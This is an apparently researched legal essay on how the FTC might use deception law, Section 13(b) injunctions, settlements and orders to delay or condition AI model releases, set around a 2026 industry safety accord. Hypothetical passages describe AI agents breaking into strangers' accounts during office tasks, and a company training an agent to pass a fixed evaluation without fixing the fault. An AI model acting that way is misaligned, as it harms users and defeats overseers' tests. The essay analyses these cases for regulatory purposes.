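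A strict test can also lead the agency to use other parts of its authority. Techdirt compared the children's advertising episode with the FTC's July 2026 proposal about how developers steer their chatbots' answers. That proposal relies on the FTC's authority over deception, which does not require the agency to prove an injury or weigh benefits.

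## When safety promises make a release deceptive

Section 5 also forbids deception. The FTC says it is looking for deceptive acts as well as harm to consumers in its current investigation, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). In a deception case, the FTC would compare what a company told people about its model with the facts, so it could win without predicting what the model will do to anyone.

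### The deception test

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in October 1983, and courts mostly use it. The agency must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading part must also be "material", meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer believed the claim. It also doesn't have to prove injury separately. The FTC reasoned in 1983 that if the truth would have changed people's choices, the false claim probably hurt them. It normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, meaning likely to affect those choices. A company can't defend a false claim about a model by showing that the model is beneficial.

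A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its agent never leaves the systems it has permission to use, the FTC can ask for the evidence. A developer that has never tested this has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

The D-Link case shows how much easier a deception claim can be than an unfairness claim. The FTC's unfairness claim failed, but Judge Donato let the agency proceed with claims that D-Link had misrepresented its products' security. When D-Link settled, it agreed to test its products for security flaws before releasing them and to pay for outside assessments every two years. A deception case therefore ended with conditions on the release of new technology, although D-Link agreed to them rather than having a judge impose them.

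### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

No general law requires companies to promise customers much about privacy, but since the late 1990s the FTC has sued many companies for breaking their privacy promises.

Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers that it would never share their personal information. It failed in 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued that July, before anyone had bought the list. The agency negotiated a settlement that allowed a sale only to a family-oriented business that bought the whole website and kept the promise. The bankruptcy judge did not approve the settlement, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

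The Toysmart case is useful to the FTC because the agency acted before the worst of the harm. But Toysmart had promised not to do what it was about to do. The case would be a weak precedent for stopping a model's release unless the AI company had promised not to release the model in certain circumstances.

In 2012 the FTC accused Google of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, and then getting around those settings. The FTC also alleged that Google's public claim to follow an advertising industry group's voluntary code was false. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting the allegations. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case.

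A company is free not to adopt a voluntary code, but once it tells the public that it follows one, that statement has to be true.

### What the six companies promised in the accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Trump posted the two signed pages on Truth Social, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI.

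The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
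- An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out better standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they were committed to the steps regardless.

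The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the White House task force and agreed on some, which the White House then published on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column below is an attempt to identify evidence that would show a company had failed to meet each one.

| Commitment | Date | Evidence of a breach |
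|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | No such team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | No contract with an auditor |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | No announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | No standards, though weak ones might do |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Hard to imagine, because of the word "aim" |

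### Whether any of this could be false

Most of the dated commitments are easy to check, which is what the FTC needs, but they are also easy to keep. A company can hire an auditor on 30 December and give it no work until the summer because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The September text is more demanding, but most of it is too vague to be false. Whether controls are "robust" is a matter of judgement, and a company could nearly always find an expert to call its own robust. The passage about hacking is the exception. If a signatory's agent breaks into another stranger's server, the FTC could argue that the company had promised the public this would not happen. The company would reply that it promised controls *intended* to prevent hacking, and that no security measure works every time. I think the company has the better reading, unless it had no controls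 or its staff knew that they did not work.

Internal emails would matter a lot in a deception case. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, but a judge will find a public assurance much more troubling if the people who wrote it had been warned that it was wrong. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the July attack on Hugging Face.

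The December dates are also a problem for the FTC because the White House announced them, and deception is about what a company tells people. Unless OpenAI or Google repeated the deadlines to its own customers, it could say that it had made no claim to them. The September accord is better for the FTC on this point because an executive of each company signed it.

Private promises can't support a deception case. In August the leading developers agreed to a voluntary scheme that lets the government review their most advanced models, but the administration decided not to publish the terms, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. A company that broke those terms could hardly have misled consumers, who had never seen them.

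### Promises about the release itself

Nothing in the accord commits a company to hold back a model. If the outside auditor reported that the controls were failing, the company could still release the model immediately and promise to fix the controls. The accord calls for controls during training, but release does not depend on their results.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump replaced Biden's AI policies, but that did not withdraw the companies' own statements. If one of the companies released a leading model with no outside testing, it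 would arguably break a promise it never withdrew.

The companies go further in their own safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer lists dangerous abilities and says what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* promised that OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until it had safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk. But OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protection.

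The FTC would do best to concentrate on procedure, because it could probably never prove that OpenAI was wrong to consider a risk sufficiently small. It could, however, prove that nobody at OpenAI had assessed the risk, or that executives had released the model even though the people responsible for the assessment had concluded the risk was too large.

Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. A company that openly replaces a promise before breaking it has not deceived anyone who buys the next model. The FTC has objected, however, when companies quietly changed their terms for customers who had signed up under the old ones.

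Google may already have broken one of the 2023 commitments, a promise to publish reports on significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking its word, which Google denied. The FTC is not known to have acted, and if it had, the obvious remedy would have been for Google to publish the document.

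### Whether customers rely on safety promises

Hardly any ChatGPT users have read OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A company's lawyers would say that such documents are written for governments and researchers and therefore cannot affect what consumers buy.

This defence is weaker for the accord. The signatories wrote that their four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they can't easily argue that the accord was never meant for customers. Also, under the legal test, a claim only has to be *likely* to affect people's choices, and safety claims are presumed to meet that test.

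The FTC's best evidence would come from businesses. A hospital or small accounting firm considering giving an AI agent access to its files may well ask how the developer tests the agent, and may refuse to buy if the answer is bad. If the sales staff reply by sending the safety framework, the framework becomes part of the marketing. The FTC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safeguards and marketing, which would let its lawyers check whether the marketing matches the safeguards.

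### A company that skips its audit

Suppose a company's website says, "An independent auditor tests every new model before release." The audit takes six weeks. A rival launches something impressive, so the company cancels the audit and releases its new model on 1 March without changing the website.

The FTC would have a strong case because the claim was express and false, it concerned safety, and a reasonable customer would have taken it literally. The agency would not need to show that the model was dangerous. Even if an audit in April found nothing wrong with the model, the company would still have deceived the people who bought it in March.

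Stopping the release is harder, because the company could still have kept its promise until 1 March. If the FTC learned in February that the company had cancelled the audit but was still advertising it to customers, the FTC could sue then, much as it did with Toysmart. But it would have to find out in time, probably through a leak.

Even then, the company could solve its legal problem by deleting the sentence and telling its customers. If it has 5 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a tenth of them take a month's refund, the correction would cost $10 million. If the new model would bring in another 1 million subscribers, waiting six weeks for the auditor would cost about $28 million in lost revenue. A company that cared only about money would therefore correct the website and release the model. An honest description would be better for the public than a false one, but the model would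 still be unaudited, so the public would not obviously be safer.

The FTC's past cases also suggest that it would make a company correct its claims. In 2024 it settled with Evolv, which had sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student. The settlement banned the misleading claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv could go on selling the scanners. In 2025 the FTC under Ferguson took a similar approach to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the true figure was 53%. Workado had to notify its customers and stop making claims it could not support.

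A judge might order the company to wait in a few situations:

- The company insists on keeping the audit claim in its advertising. It would then have to choose between the claim and the release date.
- It is about to publish the model's weights. Nobody could recall the copies afterwards, and many of the people who download them would never see a correction.
- Customers have already built something important around the promised audit, such as a hospital system, and can't switch quickly.
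- The audit is the main reason to buy the product. Courts are readier to stop sales of a fake cancer cure than of a useful product with one false claim on the label, and a capable model is usually the latter.

Whether a release is deceptive also depends on exactly what the company promised. If its website promises only an audit before release, the company could fail the audit, release the model on schedule and still have kept its promise.

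### Companies that promise nothing

A developer can avoid most of this risk by making no safety promises. In the tractor case, the FTC decided that International Harvester's silence about the fuel cap was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had said nothing false about it. An omission can be deceptive if it turns a statement into a half-truth. Selling a product also implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose, so a shopping agent that routinely emptied its users' bank accounts would expose its maker to a deception claim whatever the maker had said. But going without outside audits isn't deceptive if the company never mentions them.

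This gives lawyers a reason to recommend fewer and vaguer promises. The developers with the most detailed safety frameworks have given the FTC the most to work with, while a careless competitor with a one-line policy has given it almost nothing. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the six signatories of the accord, so they have less to worry about on that score than Anthropic does. (Some state laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes complete silence harder.)

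But business customers want to see safety promises before they buy, which may be enough to keep the leading companies making them. That pressure is unlikely to work on a developer that gives away its models' weights and has few paying customers.

### The FTC's proposal on accurate answers

The FTC's most direct statement about deception by AI models concerns compliance with state laws and has little to do with dangerous releases. In July 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement on companies that "alter or steer" their models' answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. It warned that these companies risk deceiving consumers and could face federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

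The proposal followed from Trump's executive order of December 2025. The order claimed that Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms might force models to give false results, and told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The theory seems to be that people expect a model's best answer, so a developer deceives them if it secretly adjusts the answer to satisfy a state legislature.

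A developer worried about a discrimination law might adjust a model that ranks job applicants so that two groups do about equally well. An employer who paid for the most accurate prediction of job performance might have a fair complaint if nobody told it about the change. But if the developer explains the change in its sales material, it probably hasn't deceived anyone. The original rankings may not have been accurate either, particularly if the model learned from biased managers' decisions.

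The main criticism is that the proposal would let the FTC police opinion. Developers shape all of a chatbot's answers through training, so there is no unsteered version to compare them with. This matters little for questions with a known answer, such as the boiling point of water. But an official who says a company has distorted the truth about immigration or the causes of a recession may just disagree with the chatbot's answer. The First Amendment would limit what the FTC could order in such cases.

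The proposal is partly reasonable. A company that advertised neutral answers while secretly slanting them would be deceiving its customers under the ordinary test, but the FTC doesn't need a new policy to bring that case. The proposal also singles out changes made to comply with state law, which suggests that its aim is at least partly to discourage such laws.

A broad reading would also complicate safety work. Training a model to refuse to help with a nerve agent steers its answers, and the accord asks companies to monitor whether their models behave as intended. Most developers publish their rules about refusals, so they should be able to defend themselves. But a company might wonder why one part of the government wants it to control its models more closely while another warns it about doing so.

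No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to use its existing power, and judges would still decide what counts as deceptive and whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

### Khan's objection to self-regulation

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed the accord five days after the signing. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said on ABC. She compared the accord to the previous decade, when social media companies argued that old laws did not fit their new technology and said they would police themselves. She told viewers to take the FTC's investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because its chairman has said that Trump decides what the agency does.

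The administration answers that outsiders would struggle to do better. Duball quotes Trump telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Trump also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen and called the accord "morally binding". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI. He did not mention the FTC, which confirmed its investigation the next day.

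Opinions outside government differed too. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered.

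Trump's point about complexity is a fair objection to detailed rules written by officials who do not understand the models, but a poor reason to leave audits voluntary. A large bank's accounts are also very hard for an outsider to understand, and the law deals with that by requiring public companies to hire outside auditors. Clayton used to run the agency that enforces this requirement.

Facebook's history supports Khan, though not completely. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessment for the two years to February 2017 and found that the controls were working. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of users, which led to the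 investigation that ended in the $5 billion settlement. The FTC did enforce the company's promises, but it took years, the outside assessor missed the problem, and Facebook kept operating throughout.

Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. Trump opposes that, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after the White House meeting that the pace of the technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

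## How the FTC could get a release stopped, and how long it takes

To keep a model off the market, the FTC would need a good legal theory and either an order or the company's agreement. It can ask a federal judge for an order, which may take days in an emergency, or issue one itself after a hearing, which usually takes more than a year.

### No waiting period for AI models

Developers don't have to notify the FTC of a new model, so the agency may learn of a release only when the developer announces it publicly.

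Companies that close a large merger during the waiting period can face penalties of more than $50,000 a day, but they can go ahead if the period ends without FTC action. A new drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which usually takes most of a year after the maker submits its trial results.

The FTC does not seem to have wanted anything like this for AI. In late September 2026 a senior FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was investigating but was not asking the companies to stop or change anything. The official also said that existing law was sufficient and the FTC didn't need to wait for new legislation, according to 杨's *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, a Chinese summary of the Post's story. So about two weeks before Clayton's interview, the FTC was describing a much milder exercise than he did.

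### Asking a judge to stop a release

*Returning to the Statutory Text* (Halm, 2022) calls the early FTC "largely toothless". The agency usually had to finish its own administrative case before it could stop a company's conduct, which could continue in the meantime, sometimes for years. Congress added Section 13(b) to the FTC Act in 1973.

Section 13(b), reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 53*, lets the FTC sue when it has "reason to believe" that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the agency enforces. The judge weighs the harm an order would do against the harm it would prevent, and considers how likely the FTC is to win the case. The judge can grant a temporary restraining order, which typically lasts a couple of weeks, or a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case is over. The FTC does not have to post a bond, so a company that loses sales because of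 a mistaken order is unlikely to get the money back.

If the FTC plans to decide the case itself, it must issue its own complaint by a date the judge sets, at most 20 days after the order. Otherwise the order lapses. In consumer protection cases the agency usually avoids this deadline by asking the same judge for a permanent injunction, which Section 13(b) allows "in proper cases".

For an unreleased model, the important words are "about to violate", and the leading case on them is *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019). The FTC alleged that Shire had sent the FDA repeated meritless filings to delay cheaper copies of its antibiotic Vancocin. Shire stopped in 2012, when the FDA approved the copies. The FTC sued in 2017, arguing that Shire had the motive and opportunity to do the same with another drug.

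The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. It read Section 13(b) as covering "existing or impending conduct" and held that an old violation and a vague chance of another were not enough. In *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?*, a note for Congress, Linebaugh (2019) asked whether the agency would have to change its methods.

Other judges have since required the FTC to show that a violation is happening or about to happen. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg refused to let it seek an injunction over Facebook's decisions to cut off rival apps, because the company had last done that in 2013. After a trial in 2025 he ruled for the company, by then called Meta, because the FTC had not shown that it was still a monopoly. In 2024 a Texas judge dismissed a private equity firm from an antitrust case over an anaesthesia company, because the firm's remaining minority stake was not a continuing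 violation.

An AI company with a launch date is in a worse position than Shire, which had no known plan to act. A release three weeks away is clearly impending. A release expected in six months is harder to classify, because the Third Circuit chose not to set an outer limit on "about to violate". If the company has only started training the model, it could fairly object that the suit is premature because nobody knows yet what the model will be like.

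A company could also get the case dismissed, or at least weaken it a lot, by shelving the launch, though that would give the FTC what it wanted. *Shire* helps the FTC only with the timing, and the agency would still have to show that the release would break the law.

The Third Circuit's rulings do not bind judges in California. Judges there apply *FTC v. Evans Products* (1985), under which the FTC must show that the violation is continuing or likely to recur. That may be easier if the company's last model caused the same harm. The FTC might not have to sue in California anyway, because Section 13(b) lets it sue wherever a company does business, and a leading AI company does business nearly everywhere in the country.

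### How strong the FTC's case must be

To get a preliminary injunction, a party normally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts have traditionally asked less of the FTC. It did not have to show irreparable harm, and it could meet the first requirement by raising "serious questions" that deserved a full investigation.

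The Supreme Court cast doubt on this in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a case about a different agency. The National Labor Relations Board had won a temporary order making Starbucks rehire pro-union workers. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024) explains that some appeals courts had been applying an easier, two-part test to the board's requests. The justices held that the board must meet the usual four-part test because Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

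Companies fighting the FTC cited *Starbucks* almost immediately. The handbag makers Tapestry and Capri, which wanted to merge, argued that the "serious questions" test was now wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Spars With Tapestry, Capri Over Legal Test for Merger Freeze*. The FTC's best answer is that the labour board's statute lets judges grant whatever temporary relief is "just and proper", whereas Section 13(b) specifies what they must weigh and doesn't include irreparable harm.

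Courts have not settled which test applies. In the handbag case, Judge Jennifer Rochon blocked the merger in October 2024 after finding that the FTC met its burden under either test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Tapestry/Capri Handbag Merger Temporarily Halted by S.D.N.Y* (2024). Nearly a year after *Starbucks*, the Ninth Circuit still applied the older test in *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), which concerned Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard. The FTC lost that case, having argued that the judge should resolve every factual dispute in its favour at this stage. The Ninth Circuit answered that an injunction is "an extraordinary and drastic remedy" which the agency must justify.

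The choice of test may matter less than the lawyers suggest. In *Class 4 Homework Assignment*, a model answer for Georgetown law students, Collins (2025) found no modern merger case in which a court granted the FTC an injunction on "serious questions" alone. Judges examine the merits closely because an injunction usually decides the dispute.

An AI company's lawyers would surely cite *Starbucks*, but irreparable harm could be the easiest part for the FTC to prove, because money can't undo a death and nobody can recall published weights. The FTC would have more trouble showing that it would probably win the case.

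One merger case is encouraging for the FTC. In January 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of a heart valve device. Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out that the FDA had not yet cleared any product in that market. So a judge can act to protect the future customers of a product that nobody can buy yet. But merger law is about prediction, and the FTC only has to show a "reasonable probability" that a deal will substantially reduce competition. It would have a harder time persuading a court that an AI model will injure people, a kind of forecast that courts have seldom had to assess under Section 5.

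### How quickly judges decide

Judges can act quickly against apparent fraud. According to Mondaq (2026), the FTC sued 12 defendants in Florida in early January 2026 over an allegedly deceptive scheme to sell health insurance. On 15 January the judge ordered them to stop misleading customers and froze their assets, and an agreed preliminary injunction was in place by 28 January.

The FTC sometimes asks for such orders without telling the defendants, as it did in a case against the companies behind the Wisey app, according to an FTC court document. It usually argues that the defendants might hide money or destroy records if they knew. That argument would be hard to make about OpenAI or Anthropic.

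Rich companies that fight back take longer to stop. *Merger Antitrust Litigation* (Collins, 2026) puts the usual time from complaint to merger injunction at about six and a half months. In the heart valve case, the FTC sued in August and won in January after a six-day trial. Settling is not always quicker. The FTC sued Air AI on 25 August 2025, accusing it of deceptively marketing AI-powered business coaching, and the agreed final order came on 24 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

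The Microsoft case was much faster, taking 28 days from the request to the ruling. The judge ruled on 10 July 2023 after a five-day hearing, and the deal was due to close on 18 July. But the FTC had started its in-house case six months earlier and had already collected most of the evidence. The agency could not count on that head start with a model it had just heard about.

When a judge blocks a merger, the companies give up; Collins knows of none in the last 40 years that went on to a full trial. An AI company probably would not abandon its whole line of products, but a leading model goes out of date within months, so a six-month injunction could last for most of its commercial life. A judge who understood this would want strong evidence before granting one.

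### The FTC's own hearings

The FTC can also bring a case before an administrative law judge, an FTC employee who hears the evidence and recommends a decision. The commissioners then make the final decision. If they find a violation, they issue a cease-and-desist order, and the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The order normally takes effect after those 60 days, even if the company has appealed, unless the FTC or the court suspends it. Each violation of a final order can cost the company more than $50,000.

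This is far too slow for a model that is about to come out. The FTC Act requires at least 30 days between the complaint and the hearing, and the agency's rules normally set the gap at eight months, or five if the FTC is also seeking an injunction. Collins estimates that the whole process takes at least 18 months. The in-house case against Microsoft began in December 2022 and was still open in May 2025, according to a filing published by the FTC (2025), although Microsoft had completed the purchase 19 months earlier. The agency dropped the case later that month.

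Companies also argue that the hearings themselves are unconstitutional. Since *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), they can take that argument directly to a federal judge, though they don't always win. In February 2025, a judge refused to halt one of these proceedings (FTC, 2025).

Ferguson probably wouldn't choose this route for an AI company. In February 2026 he announced that the FTC would take merger challenges directly to federal court. Collins attributes this partly to Ferguson's and Meador's belief that an agency under the president's control should not be both prosecutor and judge. The policy covers only mergers, and a later Commission could reverse it, but the same reasoning applies to a case over an AI model.

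### Settlements and rules

Most companies that the FTC accuses settle, and a settlement is the quickest way to delay a release if the company would rather delay than fight the case. In a consent order, the company usually admits nothing and accepts terms that often last 20 years. The commissioners vote on the order, take public comments for 30 days, and then make it final. The Rytr order took about three months from announcement to final approval, but a company can stop selling a product the day it signs, or as soon as its lawyers contact the FTC.

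Writing a general rule takes years. The FTC can make a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice only if it has reason to believe the practice is prevalent, which would be hard to say of one company's new model. It must also publish its proposal, give people a chance to be heard and analyse the costs. A fairly simple rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took a little over two years.

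The FTC spent five years on its rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel and finished it in October 2024. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the rule out on 8 July 2025 (FTC, 2025) because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives.

The FTC tried a shorter procedure when it banned most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. A U.S. district court ruled in *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (2024) that the agency has no power to make binding rules on unfair methods of competition that way, and the FTC later dropped its appeal. A rule on testing agents before release could still be useful in the long run, since the FTC would not have to argue each case from scratch. But it would closely resemble the industry-wide regulation Ferguson says he opposes.

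### How far FTC orders have gone

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. The next year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

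These deletion orders were based on how the companies had obtained their data, and nobody claimed that the models were dangerous. The FTC could seek the same remedy for a leading AI model if its developer had trained it on illegally collected data, and privacy is one of the subjects of the current investigation. But a judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that cost billions of dollars because of a small part of its training data. Everalbum and WW both agreed to delete their models, so no judge had to decide whether the remedy was fair.

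The Rite Aid order, which bans the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for five years, is closer to a ban on a dangerous product. The FTC alleged that the chain's system produced thousands of false matches. One person's picture set off more than 900 alerts across more than 130 stores in five days. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. After the ban, the company must test any similar system before adopting it, and must stop using the system if it cannot control the risks.

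The final conditions are roughly what a safety regulator would want from an AI developer. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in July 2020, more than three years before the settlement. It was also a buyer of the technology, so the order did not stop anyone from selling facial recognition to other shops.

The FTC came closest to claiming power over future releases in 2023, when it proposed to amend Meta's 2020 privacy order. The amendment would have barred Meta from launching new or modified products until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. Meta asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop the FTC from reopening the case, but the judge refused. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

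If the FTC can impose that condition on Meta, it might be able to make AI releases wait for an outside safety assessor. But the FTC considered Meta a repeat offender, and Meta was already bound by a detailed order. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to be under any FTC order, so the agency would first have to prove or settle a case against them.

The FTC appears never to have stopped an AI model before its release. In Everalbum, WW, Rite Aid and Rytr, it acted after people had started using the product. Clayton was therefore predicting something new, although the lack of precedent doesn't show that the agency would lose if it tried.

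A new kind of order could fail for vagueness, as one did in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. The Eleventh Circuit assumed that the company's poor security had been unfair but threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD which acts to stop. The court reasoned that if experts for the FTC and LabMD later disagreed about whether a reasonable programme needed a certain feature, a judge could not punish the company for leaving it out. This final ruling came nearly five years after the FTC's complaint, and by then LabMD had stopped testing patients' samples.

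An order against releasing one named model would easily be specific enough, but it would be harder to specify when the ban ends. "Until the model is reasonably safe" would be too vague, as the LabMD order was. "Until an agreed evaluator has run these 500 tasks and found no unauthorised access" is clear, but somebody at the FTC would have to choose the tasks, and the company might train its agent to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

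A ban on one named model would also be easy to evade, since the company could retrain the model slightly and rename it. To prevent this, the FTC would want the order to cover later versions with the same fault, so it would have to define the fault.

### A model due out in 21 days

Suppose a company plans to release a new agent in 21 days. Today a former employee gives the FTC an internal test report showing that the agent broke into somebody else's account in 3% of trials while doing ordinary office tasks. The company's previous model broke into real people's accounts last spring, and some of them lost money. The company has no plan to add a safeguard.

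The invented timetable below assumes that the FTC moves about as fast as it plausibly could.

| Day | Federal court | FTC's own hearing | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff take a sworn statement from the former employee | Same | Staff call the company's lawyers |
| 7 | Commissioners vote, and the FTC sues and asks for a restraining order | Commissioners vote to issue a complaint | The company sees a draft of the complaint |
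| 10 | Judge grants a 14-day restraining order | Lawyers exchange papers | The company agrees to wait for a new test |
| 21 | The company cannot release the model | The company's formal answer is due, and it can release the model | The company keeps its promise and does not release the model |
| 24 | Judge extends the order by 14 days | No hearing yet | New test continues |
| 37 | Judge has to rule on a preliminary injunction by the next day | Earliest hearing date that the FTC Act allows | The company releases the model if it passes |
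| About 250 | Case may still be going on | Hearing normally starts | Order is probably final |

A document demand would not stop the release, and a new rule would come years too late. Only a federal court could force the company to wait, and it would have to issue a restraining order before the launch. Even at the speed of the Microsoft case, a preliminary injunction requested on day 7 would not come until day 35, two weeks after the launch.

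To get the restraining order, the FTC would need proof that the report is genuine, an expert who can explain it, and sworn evidence from people the previous model hurt. The launch date would satisfy the "about to violate" requirement. The agency would also need a draft order that the company could understand and obey.

The company might say that its testers had switched off the usual safeguards, or that a later version had fixed the fault. No judge could rerun the tests in three days. If both sides' experts seemed plausible, the judge might ask the company to postpone the launch voluntarily while a neutral party checked, and most companies would find that hard to refuse.

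If the company did not give in, the order in the table would delay the launch by 17 days, from day 21 to day 38. If the model earned $40 million a week, the delay would affect about $97 million in sales, though many customers would buy it later. On these facts the judge would probably grant the order, because the harm had already happened once and the company knew about it.

The FTC's case would be much weaker if there had been no victims last spring. The FTC would have only a worrying test result, and the company could say that nobody had ever been hurt. The judge would probably refuse to stop the release if the FTC feared a small chance of a very large disaster.

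If the company plans to publish the weights, a judge's decision after the launch would come too late. The company does not have to wait until day 21, so a phone call from the FTC on day 0 might prompt it to publish on day 1. That would be a good reason for the FTC to ask for a restraining order without telling the company, as it does with suspected fraudsters, but a judge would want evidence that the company was likely to rush. Rushing would be foolish if customers could use the model only through the company's own service, since the judge could still order the company to withdraw it and would be less inclined to believe the company's assurances.

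The settlement column is the most realistic. The company would face bad publicity, a sworn witness and a lawsuit from an agency that reports to the president, and it would only have to delay the release by a few weeks to settle. The FTC might get the delay without showing that a court would have ordered it.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

An AI company would very likely argue that an order against release violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

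The company has its best argument if it wants to publish the weights, because a file of numbers that researchers download and study somewhat resembles a scientific paper. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Weights are also harder to call speech than source code is, because programmers write code for each other to read, while nobody can learn much from reading a trained model's weights.

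The FTC would reply that it wants to stop what the model *does*. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. The government would have an easier case against an agent that breaks into bank accounts than it had against the DVD program, especially if the company runs the agent on its own computers and publishes nothing.

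The argument is harder for the FTC when the harm comes from a chatbot's words. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court, reviewing the conviction of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves, struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but kept its ban on assisting it. A judge in the Setzer case against Character.AI declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other judges may disagree. So although the suicide cases fit the FTC's consumer protection work best, a company would have a stronger free speech defence in them.

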